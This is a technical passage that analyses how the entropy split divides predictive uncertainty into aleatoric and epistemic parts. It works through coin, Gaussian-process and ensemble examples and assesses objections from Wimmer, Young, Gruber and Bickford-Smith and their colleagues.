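Another kind of ignorance remains whatever data the learner observes. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, points out that swapping two units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten different units therefore has about 3.6 million equivalent arrangements, and no data can distinguish between them. Even if the data determine the function exactly, the weights remain uncertain. Rügamer counts this as epistemic uncertainty, and it is by a measure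 based on the spread of the weights. But unlike the ignorance in Young's example, it doesn't affect any prediction, so the mutual-information term correctly excludes it.

### When a few examples fall in region 1

A training set that leaves out the relevant region completely may seem too artificial to matter. Suppose instead that a share *η* of the training examples falls in region 1. Without noise, the mutual information stays at log 2 until the first such example arrives and then drops to zero. The probability that none of *n* examples falls in region 1 is (1 − *η*)^*n*, so the expected value is

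(1 − *η*)^*n* × log 2

For any *η* above zero, this vanishes as *n* grows, as the usual definition requires. But the number of examples needed to halve the expected value grows as 1/*η*. It is 69 if one example in a hundred falls in region 1, and about 6,900 if one in ten thousand does. Young proves bounds for the noisy version that depend on *η* in the same way. With labels that are 90% reliable and one example in ten thousand from region 1, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples.

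This result also exposes a weakness in the three-way division. If region 1 receives no training examples, the uncertainty about it is mechanism-reducible. If it receives one in a trillion, the same uncertainty is entirely sample-reducible, because that class allows unlimited data, even though the two cases are practically the same for any real learner. A useful version of the division would have to specify the amount of data as well as its source.

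A theorem supports the usual belief that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with data, but only on average. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, define the *minimum excess risk* as the gap between the lowest expected loss that a learner can achieve from its data and the lowest it could achieve if it knew the parameters. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, this gap equals the expected mutual-information term. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the training data, as they assume, the gap never grows with more data, and after *n* examples it is at most 1/*n* of the total information that *n* labels carry about the parameters. For a sufficiently smooth model with *d* parameters, it shrinks roughly as *d*/(2*n*).

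This guarantee can hold even when the learner knows very little about rare cases. Suppose that one example in a thousand falls in region 1 and the learner has seen a thousand examples. The expected mutual information for a query in region 1 is still 0.255 nats, more than a third of its initial value. The average over all queries is only about 0.0003 nats, because so few of them fall in region 1. An engineer who looks only at the average would reasonably conclude that the learner has almost nothing left to learn.

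### The value of an observation

Young also asks how much any single additional observation *Z* reduces the mutual-information term. One can count the information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *J* in either order:

I(*J*; *Y*, *Z* | *D*) = I(*J*; *Z* | *D*) + I(*J*; *Y* | *D*, *Z*)

I(*J*; *Y*, *Z* | *D*) = I(*J*; *Y* | *D*) + I(*J*; *Z* | *D*, *Y*)

The right-hand sides must be equal, and rearranging them gives the expected reduction:

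I(*J*; *Y* | *D*) − I(*J*; *Y* | *D*, *Z*) = I(*J*; *Z* | *D*) − I(*J*; *Z* | *D*, *Y*)

The value of an observation is the information it gives about *J*, minus the information it would still give about *J* if the learner already knew the outcome to be predicted.

The subtraction matters when a learner chooses what to observe. Suppose the labels in a third region reveal a second hidden bit, unrelated to region 1. A label from there carries log 2 of information about the hidden bits, but it would carry just as much if the learner already knew the label in region 1, so it has no value for predicting region 1. A standard rule in active learning picks the observation that is most informative about the parameters, and it would rate this label as highly as one from region 1.

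A sensor reading can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Let *J* and *Y* be independent fair bits, and let a sensor report whether they differ (their exclusive-or). Before the reading, knowing *J* would not help to predict *Y*, so the mutual information between them is zero and all log 2 of the uncertainty about *Y* is aleatoric. After the reading, knowing *J* would determine *Y* exactly, so the mutual information is log 2 and the aleatoric term is zero.

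| Observation | Information about *J* | Information about *J* if *Y* is known | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from region 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label from region 1 | log 2 | 0 | log 2 |
| Exclusive-or sensor | 0 | log 2 | −log 2 |

Young describes the sensor as data that "manufactures" epistemic uncertainty. The sensor does increase the epistemic (mutual-information) term, but it reduces the aleatoric term by the same amount. The learner's prediction is still 1/2, so it is no more uncertain about *Y* than before.

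The sensor also breaks the requirement, in Young's own definition of a prediction problem, that the data and the outcome be independent once *J* is known. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proves that when this condition holds, new data cannot raise the mutual-information term on average. The expected reduction then equals the information that the new observation carries about the outcome, which is never negative and is zero for a label from region 0.

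A single surprising observation can still raise the epistemic term. In the noisy version of region 1, the term is 0.146 nats after one label. There is an 82% chance that the next label agrees with the first, which lowers the term to 0.021. If the labels disagree, they cancel out and the term returns to 0.368, its value before any labels. The expected value after the second label is about 0.083, so the term falls on average.

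### The Gaussian-process experiment

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points on a curve tend to have similar heights. Young uses two Gaussian processes to test whether ordinary training data can raise the mutual-information term. The two have the same statistics between −3 and 3, where all the training points lie, but outside that range one produces curves with larger swings. The hidden bit determines which process generated the curve, and the learner must predict the curve's height at 4.

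The mutual information between the bit and this height rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 training points to 0.01446 with 32. Young ran the experiment with ten random seeds and 2,000 simulated data sets for each, and the average rose at every step. This is probably because additional points constrain the curve more tightly near the edge of the range, so the two processes' predictions at 4 become sharper and easier to tell apart. At 8, the training points barely constrain the curve, and the mutual information stayed at 0.1155 throughout.

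The effect is statistically clear but small, and its interpretation depends on what *J* includes. Here *J* includes only the choice between the two processes, not the curve. The learner's ignorance of the curve is therefore counted in the supposedly aleatoric term, although the curve already exists and is hardly a matter of chance. If *J* included the curve, the data and the outcome would be independent given *J*, and the theorem of Fellaji and colleagues would rule out an average increase.

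The extra points don't make the prediction worse either. Xu and Raginsky show that additional data never raise the lowest expected loss a learner can achieve, so any rise in the mutual information must come with at least as large a fall in the other term. Young concludes that sampling more of the same data is "worth at most zero" in such cases. This is true for the mutual information about *J*, but those samples can still improve the prediction.

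Young turns the result into a statistical test of the hypothesis that the training data cannot distinguish the possible values of *J*. If the hypothesis is true, more training data can't lower the expected mutual information, so a significant fall rejects it. With 8,000 simulated data sets at each of two sample sizes, 2 and 24, the test requires a fall of more than 0.02105 nats, which keeps the rate of false rejections at or below 5%. The test rejected the hypothesis in none of ten runs on the pair of processes just described, and in all ten runs on a pair that differ inside the training range, for which the expected mutual information fell by about 0.036 nats.

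The test works in only one direction. A flat curve may simply mean that learning is slow, and even a rising curve is not conclusive. In one of Young's examples the term rose until there were about 12 training points and then fell as the data began to identify the right process. The test also requires an exact calculation of the mutual information, which is possible when a researcher has written down all the candidate processes but not for an ordinary neural network. (Young argues separately that the disagreement within an ensemble is no substitute.)

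### Did anyone mean more of the same data?

The obvious objection is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more draws from the training distribution. Many definitions support this reading. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) includes better modelling and theory among what can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it partly to a lack of data describing "all regions of operation, including rare events". Fellaji and colleagues refer to data "in the vicinity of the input", which in Young's example would mean data from region 1.

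Other definitions are closer to the one Young attacks. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, suggests that reducibility could define them, and lists more training observations and better prior knowledge as the ways to reduce the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use both readings of "reducible". In their Swahili example, the missing information would come from a dictionary rather than another draw from any training distribution. But when they ask what "reducible" means for a learning algorithm, they begin by considering more training data with the distribution of cases held fixed.

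Young replies that the broad reading gives up the definition as stated, because it makes reducibility relative to an acquisition class. If the class is unrestricted, the definition adds nothing to the measure. Young also argues that researchers still use the narrow reading in practice, whatever they say when asked. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. Researchers validate their estimates of epistemic uncertainty by showing that the estimates shrink as the data set grows, and at least one widely used method, deep evidential regression, builds this shrinkage into its formula.

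The argument about validation is the most convincing part of this reply. If researchers reward an estimate for shrinking everywhere, they will prefer one that wrongly falls to zero in region 1 to one that correctly stays at log 2. Fellaji and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it requires only that the estimate never rise as the training set grows, so a flat estimate passes. Xu and Raginsky's theorem also justifies expecting shrinkage on average when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but success on those cases is not evidence about region 1.

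The argument about data collection is weaker. In the active-learning system that Fellaji and colleagues describe, the system asks an expert to label an input when its epistemic uncertainty about that input is high. If the input is in region 1, this is the observation the learner needs. The system fails only if it never encounters an input from region 1, or if it responds by collecting examples from region 0 instead. An agent that avoids unfamiliar situations because its uncertainty about them is high could keep itself from encountering region 1.

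### What depends on the set-up

The uncertainty stays at log 2 permanently only if no training example ever falls in region 1 and the learner is certain that the two regions are unrelated. Real learners usually assume some similarity between cases, and they are often right to. Doctors can learn something about children from trials on adults, so more adult data would remove some of their uncertainty about children, though perhaps not much.

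We would need to specify a source of data even without these features. Whenever the learner will face cases that are rare in training, "more data" can mean either a few examples of those cases or a very large number of ordinary ones. Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, likewise distinguish the process that generates the training data from the one that generates the evaluation cases.

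Young notes that a learner which predicts 1/2 in region 1 passes every test of calibration. This is true across many repetitions of the whole problem, since the hidden bit is 1 in half of them. But in any single repetition, all the labels in region 1 are the same, so a few test cases from there would show that 1/2 is a poor forecast and would also remove the uncertainty. Test cases from region 0 would reveal nothing, because 1/2 is the correct forecast there.

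The measure can also fail if the learner starts with the wrong assumptions. A second learner might assume that the labels in region 1 are fair coin tosses, like those in region 0. Given the same training data as Young's learner, it also predicts 1/2, but its assumption leaves nothing to learn, so its mutual-information term is zero and its aleatoric term is log 2. No amount of data from region 0 could show which learner is right.

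## The entropy split and the objections to it

The entropy split can divide uncertainty in opposite ways for two learners who both predict heads with probability 1/2, because it depends on each learner's whole second-order belief. Neil Houlsby and others proposed using the mutual-information term in 2011 for active learning, where the aim is to learn about the parameters. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that researchers now use the same term to measure uncertainty about the outcome. This is mathematically valid because mutual information is symmetric, meaning that the parameters and the outcome carry equal information about each other. However, Wimmer and colleagues doubt that mutual information measures ignorance.

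### Deriving the split

Let *θ* be a first-order distribution and let E be an average over the learner's second-order belief. Averaging the candidate distributions gives the learner's prediction:

*p*(*y*) = E[*p*(*y* | *θ*)]

The total uncertainty is the entropy of this averaged prediction:

H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

If the learner knew the true *θ*, the remaining entropy would be H(*Y* | *θ*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *θ*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *θ*). The average of this quantity over the learner's belief is the aleatoric term:

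H(*Y* | Θ) = E[H(*Y* | *θ*)]

The epistemic term is the difference between the two. Because *p*(*y*) is itself an average of the *p*(*y* | *θ*), the difference simplifies to

I(*Y*; Θ) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | Θ) = E[Σ *p*(*y* | *θ*) log₂ (*p*(*y* | *θ*) / *p*(*y*))]

The sum inside the brackets is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the candidate distribution to the averaged prediction. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. So the epistemic term is the average divergence from each candidate's prediction to the averaged prediction.

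### The three coins in bits

For coin A, which the learner knows to be fair, there is one candidate and it agrees with the average, so the epistemic term is zero. For coin C, which has two heads or two tails, each candidate has zero entropy, so the aleatoric term is zero. For coin B, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, the aleatoric term is an integral over the uniform belief. The average of −*θ* log₂ *θ* is 1/(4 ln 2), or about 0.36, and tails contribute the same amount, so the aleatoric term is about 0.72.

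| | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin B | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Coin C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epistemic uncertainty is only 0.28 bits, even though the learner knows nothing about the coin, because most biases leave the next toss hard to predict even for someone who knows the bias. A coin that lands heads 30% of the time, for example, still has an entropy of 0.88 bits.

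### The version for ensembles

For a large neural network, researchers replace the belief with the predictions of an ensemble's members. The total is the entropy of the members' average prediction, the aleatoric term is the average of their entropies, and the epistemic term is the difference. Five members that give heads probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a total of 1 bit, an aleatoric term of 0.74 and an epistemic term of 0.26, which is close to the exact answer for coin B. This version weights all members equally. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) instead weights each member by the probability it gave to the training data, as Bayes' rule requires if all members start out equally plausible.

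Small ensembles underestimate the epistemic term. If you draw five members at random from the belief about coin C, there is a one in sixteen chance that they are all two-headed or all two-tailed, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty is then zero. The average estimate over all possible draws is 0.83 bits instead of 1. The same happens with real networks. When Wimmer and colleagues cut an image-classifying ensemble from ten members to five, the aleatoric term hardly changed but the epistemic term fell by about a sixth.

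### Six properties

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties, A0 to A5, that they think measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty (TU, AU and EU) should have. Here *Q* is the learner's second-order belief and *Q*′ is a changed version of it. The last column shows whether each property holds when the outcome has two possible values.

| Property | In symbols | Does the entropy split have it? |
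|---|---|---|
| A0. No measure is ever negative | TU, AU, EU ≥ 0 | Yes |
| A1. A learner certain of the first-order distribution has no epistemic uncertainty | EU(*Q*) = 0 if *Q* puts all its weight on one *θ* | Yes |
| A2. Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for the uniform belief | EU(*Q*) ≤ EU(uniform), TU(*Q*) ≤ TU(uniform) | Total: yes, with ties. Epistemic: no |
| A3. Spreading the belief out around the same mean raises both | Strict: EU(*Q*′) > EU(*Q*), TU(*Q*′) > TU(*Q*). Weak: the same with ≥ | Epistemic: yes, even strictly. Total: only weakly |
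| A4. Shifting the belief towards even odds raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | AU(*Q*′) ≥ AU(*Q*), TU(*Q*′) ≥ TU(*Q*), or strictly > | Total: yes. Aleatoric: not always, for lopsided beliefs |
| A5. Shifting the belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty alone | EU(*Q*′) = EU(*Q*) | No |

The exception to A4 is tiny. A learner that assigns 90% probability to a bias of 0.45 and 10% to a bias of 0.95 has an aleatoric term of 0.922 bits. Lowering both biases by 0.02 moves the mean away from even odds but raises the term to 0.924 bits.

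Wimmer and colleagues base their case on A2, A3 and A5. Total entropy violates the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the mean of the belief, so coins A, B and C all get one bit. They find it odd that a learner who knows a lot about the coin has the same total as one who knows nothing about it. But the total measures uncertainty about the next toss, and a single bet on that toss is worth the same with all three coins. Wimmer and colleagues grant that one could argue this. If the total rose with the spread of the belief, it would no longer measure how unpredictable the next toss is.

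They also claim, mistakenly, that mutual information violates A3. To spread a belief around the same mean, you add a random amount that averages zero to each bias the learner considers possible. This always lowers the average entropy of the candidates, because the graph of entropy against bias curves downwards everywhere. The total stays the same because the mean does, so the epistemic term rises. In their example, the belief changes from an even split between biases of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief. This moves the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is not a spread of the required kind, and the epistemic term rises anyway, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits.

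A worse problem is that A2 and the strict version of A3 contradict each other. If we replace each bias *θ* in the belief about coin B with a two-headed coin with probability *θ* and a two-tailed coin otherwise, the result is the belief about coin C. The average is still *θ*, so this counts as spreading the belief around the same mean. Strict A3 therefore requires more epistemic uncertainty for coin C than for coin B, while A2 requires that nothing exceed coin B. No measure can satisfy both, so failing one of them is hardly a fault of mutual information.

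The weak version of A3 is compatible with A2 only if coins B and C both have the highest possible epistemic uncertainty. ICLR Blogposts wrongly concludes the opposite, that the properties force coin C's epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero.

### Shifting a belief sideways

The entropy split does violate A5, though by much less than Wimmer and colleagues report. They compare a uniform belief over biases from 0.3 to 0.7 with a uniform belief over biases from 0.45 to 0.85. The intervals have the same length, which suggests that the learner is equally well informed in both cases, but the epistemic terms differ. Wimmer and colleagues report terms of 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the integrals come to 0.039 and 0.043.

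Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that a measure of uncertainty follows from the choice of a loss function and doesn't need axioms of its own. The entropy split follows from the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under this loss, the natural scale for a probability is its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out the regions near 0 and 1. On that scale, the first interval is 1.69 long and the second is 1.94, so the shift that Wimmer and colleagues describe as preserving the spread does not preserve it there.

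If the belief about the bias isn't too wide, the epistemic term in nats is roughly the variance of the bias divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the mean. The same variance therefore produces a larger epistemic term as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

This can be the right behaviour. Suppose two experts put the chance of an accident at 45% and 55%, and another two put it at 0% and 10%. The experts in each pair differ by ten points, but if you think they are equally likely to be right, the epistemic term is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.052 bits for the second. A single accident would be almost no evidence of who is right in the first pair, but in the second it would prove the expert who said 0% wrong.

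Someone whose losses depend only on the size of the gap would want the two pairs to count equally, and they do under the variance of the bias. Alamri and colleagues explain why the epistemic term moves but give no reason to prefer the logarithmic loss in any particular problem. A5 is therefore a reason to check which loss you care about, but it doesn't show that the measure is broken.

### Coin B or coin C

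The remaining objection, from Wimmer and colleagues, is that mutual information ranks coins B and C in the wrong order. It gives coin C 1 bit and coin B only 0.28, although a learner that has narrowed coin C's bias to two values knows far more than one with a uniform belief about coin B's. They conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

Researchers who study *credal sets* have long distinguished conflict from ignorance. A credal set represents a belief as a set of probability distributions with no weights attached. Shaker and Hüllermeier explain that these researchers call ignorance *non-specificity* and measure it by generalising a formula that Ralph Hartley published in 1928. Hartley's measure is the logarithm of the number of possibilities left open, so two possibilities count as one bit and eight as three.

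This approach ranks coins B and C equally rather than favouring B. The generalised formula starts from the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives to each outcome. For both B and C, that probability is 0 for heads and 0 for tails, so the formula gives each coin one bit of epistemic uncertainty. It gives coin A none. A2 and the weak version of A3 require this tie between B and C.

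The other side of the dispute holds that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when learning the parameter would settle the outcome. Alamri and colleagues argue for this in terms of distance, saying that the epistemic term is large when the candidate models are far from their average. Both candidates for coin C are as far from 1/2 as possible, whereas the uniform belief includes many biases near 1/2, which barely differ from the average.

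According to ICLR Blogposts, the two positions are equally well grounded. Someone who measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training examples can't rank the coins without knowing what else the learner has seen.

The disagreement mostly disappears once people say what they want to predict. The epistemic term in the table is for a single toss, but the same formula applies to a longer run if we let *Y* be the next *n* tosses.

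| Tosses to predict | Mutual information with the bias, coin B | Mutual information with the bias, coin C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.03 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 1 |

The learner gets all the information there is about coin C, one bit, from the first toss. It learns coin B's bias slowly, but there is no limit to how precisely the bias can be known, so the total information from coin B keeps growing and overtakes coin C's at the seventh toss. Wimmer and colleagues are right that the learner has more left to find out about coin B, and Alamri and colleagues are right that its ignorance about coin C harms the next prediction more. Mutual information can measure both. But people usually compute it for a single outcome, which covers only the next prediction, so an engineer shouldn't use that value to judge how much a model still has to learn about its subject.

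### A guess about chance

The aleatoric term has a more serious problem. Its name suggests a property of the coin, which would be H(*Y* | *θ*) for the true bias. The learner doesn't know the true bias, so it averages H(*Y* | *θ*) over its belief about *θ*, and any errors in that belief affect the average. ICLR Blogposts cites a remark by Hüllermeier and others that an agent with epistemic uncertainty is also uncertain about the amount of aleatoric uncertainty.

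Coin B shows how large the error can be. Before any tosses, the aleatoric term is 0.72, and the truth could be anything from 0 to 1. Here is what happens as the learner collects data, in bits:

| Tosses seen | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 5 heads in 10 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 10 heads in 10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 50 heads in 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
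| 100 heads in 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

If the coin is fair, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit and the aleatoric term rises towards it. If the coin has two heads, the true value is zero and the term falls. After ten heads in a row from a two-headed coin, the split assigns 0.36 bits to chance and only 0.05 to the learner's ignorance, although all of the learner's uncertainty comes from ignorance. The ten flips have halved the aleatoric term, even though the usual definition calls aleatoric uncertainty irreducible.

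Wimmer and colleagues say that the aleatoric term is neither a true expectation nor an upper or lower bound on the real quantity. They are right about the bounds, but the term is an expectation under the learner's own belief. If a coherent learner averages the term over all the results it thinks might follow, weighted by their probabilities, it gets 0.72 again however many tosses there are. The term is a fair guess in that sense, but its accuracy depends on where the belief came from.

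The figure of 0.72 would be justified if the coin came from a factory that made coins of every bias in equal numbers, since it would then be the average entropy of the factory's coins. A learner that chose the uniform belief only because it had no idea what else to choose has much less justification for the figure. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent ignorance about a bias, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives a split for coin B of 0.56 aleatoric and 0.44 epistemic. Two learners that have seen no tosses can therefore attribute different amounts of their uncertainty to chance because they started with different priors.

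This objection does refute the common reading of the aleatoric term as the amount of noise in the data. That reading is safe only when the epistemic uncertainty about the noise is small, and a small epistemic term doesn't guarantee this, as the row with ten heads shows. The aleatoric term is still a valid statement of what the learner currently believes about the noise.

### Whether the parts should add up

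If ignorance affects the aleatoric term, it may seem wrong to add the two terms as though they were separate quantities. Wimmer and colleagues support this objection with a short proof. Suppose that a learner with no data has the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty, and that both measures have the same maximum. If the parts add up to the total, the aleatoric part must be zero, even though the true aleatoric uncertainty could well be positive. They argue that ideal measures therefore can't be additive, and that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

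The proof is correct, but the entropy split doesn't meet its assumptions, since the learner with no data about coin B has an epistemic term of 0.28. The argument works against additive measures that satisfy A2. Anyone who doesn't accept A2 for a single outcome can ignore the argument.

Credal measures behave as the proof describes. One of them subtracts non-specificity from the highest entropy in the set, which gives coin B an aleatoric uncertainty of zero. Shaker and Hüllermeier tested several measures by letting classifiers decline the cases they were least sure of and measuring how fast accuracy rose on the rest. They used random forests of ten decision trees on standard data sets and averaged the results over 100 runs. Non-specificity seemed to do somewhat better than mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But the aleatoric measure obtained by subtraction did badly,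 so a measure can fit the theory of lower bounds and still be poor at identifying which predictions will fail.

Gruber and colleagues object to additivity with an example that has nothing to do with entropy. Fit a straight line to some data and use it to predict a new observation. The standard prediction interval extends on either side of the line by

*t* × *σ̂* × √(1 + *v*)

where *σ̂* is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The number *v* is smaller when there are more data and larger when the new input lies far from them. The 1 under the root represents the noise and *v* represents uncertainty about where the line should go. The multiplier *t* depends on the confidence level and the number of observations. Gruber and colleagues conclude that even in this very simple model one cannot split the total uncertainty additively.

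That is true of the width of the interval. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 4 and *v* is 9/16, so that the position of the line has a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is 5, not 7, but the variances, 16 and 9, do add up to the total variance of 25. Gruber and colleagues' decomposition of the squared error is additive for the same reason. So this part of the objection shows only that one should add variances instead of widths.

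The formula also supports a better objection. The uncertainty about the line is proportional to the noise, so a designer can't vary the two parts independently. If the noise doubles to 8 and the inputs stay the same, the standard deviation of the line's position doubles to 6. This dependence doesn't show up in every measure. If the learner knows the noise level and starts with no preference among lines, the mutual-information term is ½ log₂(1 + *v*), which is 0.32 bits at both noise levels because it depends only on the ratio of the uncertainty about the line to the noise.

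The factor *t* accounts for uncertainty about the noise level. For a 90% interval, *t* is about 1.64 when data are plentiful and 2.35 for a line fitted to five points, which makes the interval 43% wider. This factor multiplies the combined noise and uncertainty about the line.

The addition in the entropy split is still correct, since two quantities can depend on each other and sum exactly to a third. But a change in one term is not evidence that only one kind of uncertainty has changed.

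### The experiments

Wimmer and colleagues also looked for incoherent behaviour in practice. They trained classifiers on CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. One method was an ensemble of ten networks. The other was the *Laplace approximation*, which fits a bell-shaped distribution around the weights of a single trained network and draws ten sets of weights from it. They averaged the results over three runs and scaled each measure so that the highest possible entropy equals 1.

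They first varied the amount of training data from 1% of the images to all of them. They expected the epistemic term to fall and the aleatoric term to approach its true value from below. In three of the four combinations of method and data set, the aleatoric term started high and fell instead. The largest fall was for the CIFAR10 ensemble:

| Share of training images | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
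|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The photographs didn't become any clearer between the first row and the last, so at least one of the aleatoric estimates must be badly wrong. The two-headed coin showed the same problem on a smaller scale. An exact Bayesian learner whose prior favored very noisy labels would produce the same pattern, so the fall in the estimates isn't evidence against the formula. But it would have been a mistake to conclude from the 0.71 that more photographs wouldn't help.

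The epistemic term rose when the training data increased from 1% to 2%. A plausible explanation is that networks trained on very few images all made vague predictions, and vague predictions differ little from each other.

Wimmer and colleagues next lowered the resolution of the images. When MNIST digits were reduced to 3×3 pixels, the ensemble's aleatoric term rose from 0.005 to 0.53, as it should. Its epistemic term rose only from 0.003 to 0.012, which they consider implausible because accuracy had collapsed. The small increase seems reasonable, though. Nine pixels don't contain enough information to identify a digit, and after tens of thousands of examples there is little left to learn about how those pixels relate to the digits.

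The most worrying result is that the two methods gave very different estimates. With 1% of the MNIST data, the epistemic term was 0.017 for the ensemble and 0.77 for the Laplace approximation, more than forty times as high. The aleatoric terms were 0.034 and 0.009, respectively. Wimmer and colleagues also used both methods to train models to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods, but almost all of the increase was in the epistemic term for the Laplace approximation, while it was divided between the two terms for the ensemble.

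The formula was the same each time, so the differences must come from the beliefs the two methods produced. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method can change the results considerably even when accuracy is similar. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that the values researchers get for entropy and mutual information depend on how they approximate the learner's belief, but only weak evidence about the measures themselves.

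## Deriving uncertainty from the loss

Bickford-Smith and colleagues start from a decision, whereas most disputes about the entropy split are over whether a given formula behaves as a measure of ignorance should. An agent has to act without knowing some fact, and a loss function assigns a loss to each action for each way the fact could turn out. The agent's uncertainty is the loss it expects from its best action, judged by its own beliefs.

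### The best achievable loss

Let *z* be the unknown fact, *a* the action and *ℓ*(*a*, *z*) the loss. The uncertainty is

*h* = min over *a* of E[*ℓ*(*a*, *z*)]

where E averages over the agent's belief about *z*. Different losses turn this definition into different familiar measures.

Suppose the agent has to guess a number and loses the square of its error. The expected loss is

E[(*a* − *z*)²] = (*a* − E[*z*])² + Var(*z*)

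The guess affects only the first term, and guessing the mean reduces that term to zero. The variance is left over, so for this loss the uncertainty is the variance.

Under the logarithmic loss, an agent that forecasts *q* loses −log *q*(*z*) when the outcome is *z*. If its belief is *p*, its expected loss is the entropy of *p* plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from *p* to *q*. The divergence is zero only when the agent reports what it believes, so the entropy is the lowest expected loss it can achieve.

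A third case is the zero-one loss, where the agent names an outcome and loses 1 if it is wrong. For a coin, the uncertainty is then the probability of the less likely side.

Bickford-Smith and colleagues conclude that the measure of uncertainty follows from the loss, so two people facing different decisions may need different measures, and nobody has to argue about which is correct in general. They also warn that low uncertainty is not evidence that the agent is right. An agent that is wrongly certain a fair coin has two heads has zero uncertainty under all three losses, and only a test against outside data would reveal the mistake.

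### Expected uncertainty reduction

To divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts, Bickford-Smith and colleagues ask how much it would fall if the agent collected more data. Suppose the agent has *n* observations and will collect *m* more by following a policy *π*. The *expected uncertainty reduction* is

EUR(*π*, *m*) = *h*ₙ − E[*h*ₙ₊ₘ]

where the average is over the data that the real world would produce under that policy. As *m* grows without limit, EUR becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and whatever remains is the irreducible part.

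To make this definite, the agent has to specify a loss, a learning method that turns data into predictions, and a data-collection policy. The policy plays the same role as Young's acquisition classes. The learning method is new, and specifying it settles the earlier dispute about fitting a straight line to a parabola. A method that fits a straight line plus noise will always predict a variance of about 0.089, so that amount is irreducible for that method, but it is reducible for a method that can fit parabolas. The definition doesn't require parameters or Bayes' rule, so it also covers an ordinary neural network.

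Because the average is over real data, the reducible part can be negative. Suppose a learner starts with a uniform belief about a fair coin's bias and sees one toss land heads. It now gives heads a probability of 2/3, so its prediction has an entropy of 0.92 bits. With endless data it would settle on 1/2, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The "irreducible part" is therefore larger than the total, and the "reducible part" is −0.08 bits. The difference is a sensible forecast of how the learner's uncertainty will change, but it is odd to call either 1 bit or −0.08 bits a part of 0.92 bits.

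Nobody can collect unlimited data or know exactly what data the world would produce. Bickford-Smith and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much a realistic amount of new data would reduce uncertainty, using the learner's own model to simulate the observations. They think dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts deserves less emphasis in practice.

### What the mutual-information term estimates

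The mutual-information term involves no policy and no future data, yet researchers often read it as the amount of uncertainty that more data would remove. Bickford-Smith and colleagues show that it is an estimate of that amount. If unlimited data would reveal the true parameters, the term estimates how far the entropy of the learner's prediction will eventually fall, and it has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate under the learner's current beliefs. With little data the estimate can be very bad, because it relies on future observations predicted from beliefs that are based on hardly any evidence.

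The same number is also an estimate of something else, namely how much the next observation will tell the learner about the parameters. The learner that has seen one head shows the difference. Its mutual-information term is 0.20 bits, and the true values depend on the coin:

| Quantity, in bits | Learner's estimate | True value if the coin is fair | True value if it has two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
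| Eventual fall in the entropy of the prediction | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Expected information about the bias from the next toss | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The estimate of the next toss's information is wrong in both cases, but by much less than the estimate of the eventual fall.

Bickford-Smith and colleagues tested this with two simple models. One learned from tosses of a fair coin, and the other from numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, without knowing either value. The researchers gave the learners 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. Both learners used Bayes' rule exactly and were sure to find the truth eventually, so any error had to come from simulating future data badly. The errors shrank as the data accumulated, and the term estimated the information from the next observation better than it estimated the long-run fall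 in entropy. The researchers don't claim that this holds in every setting.

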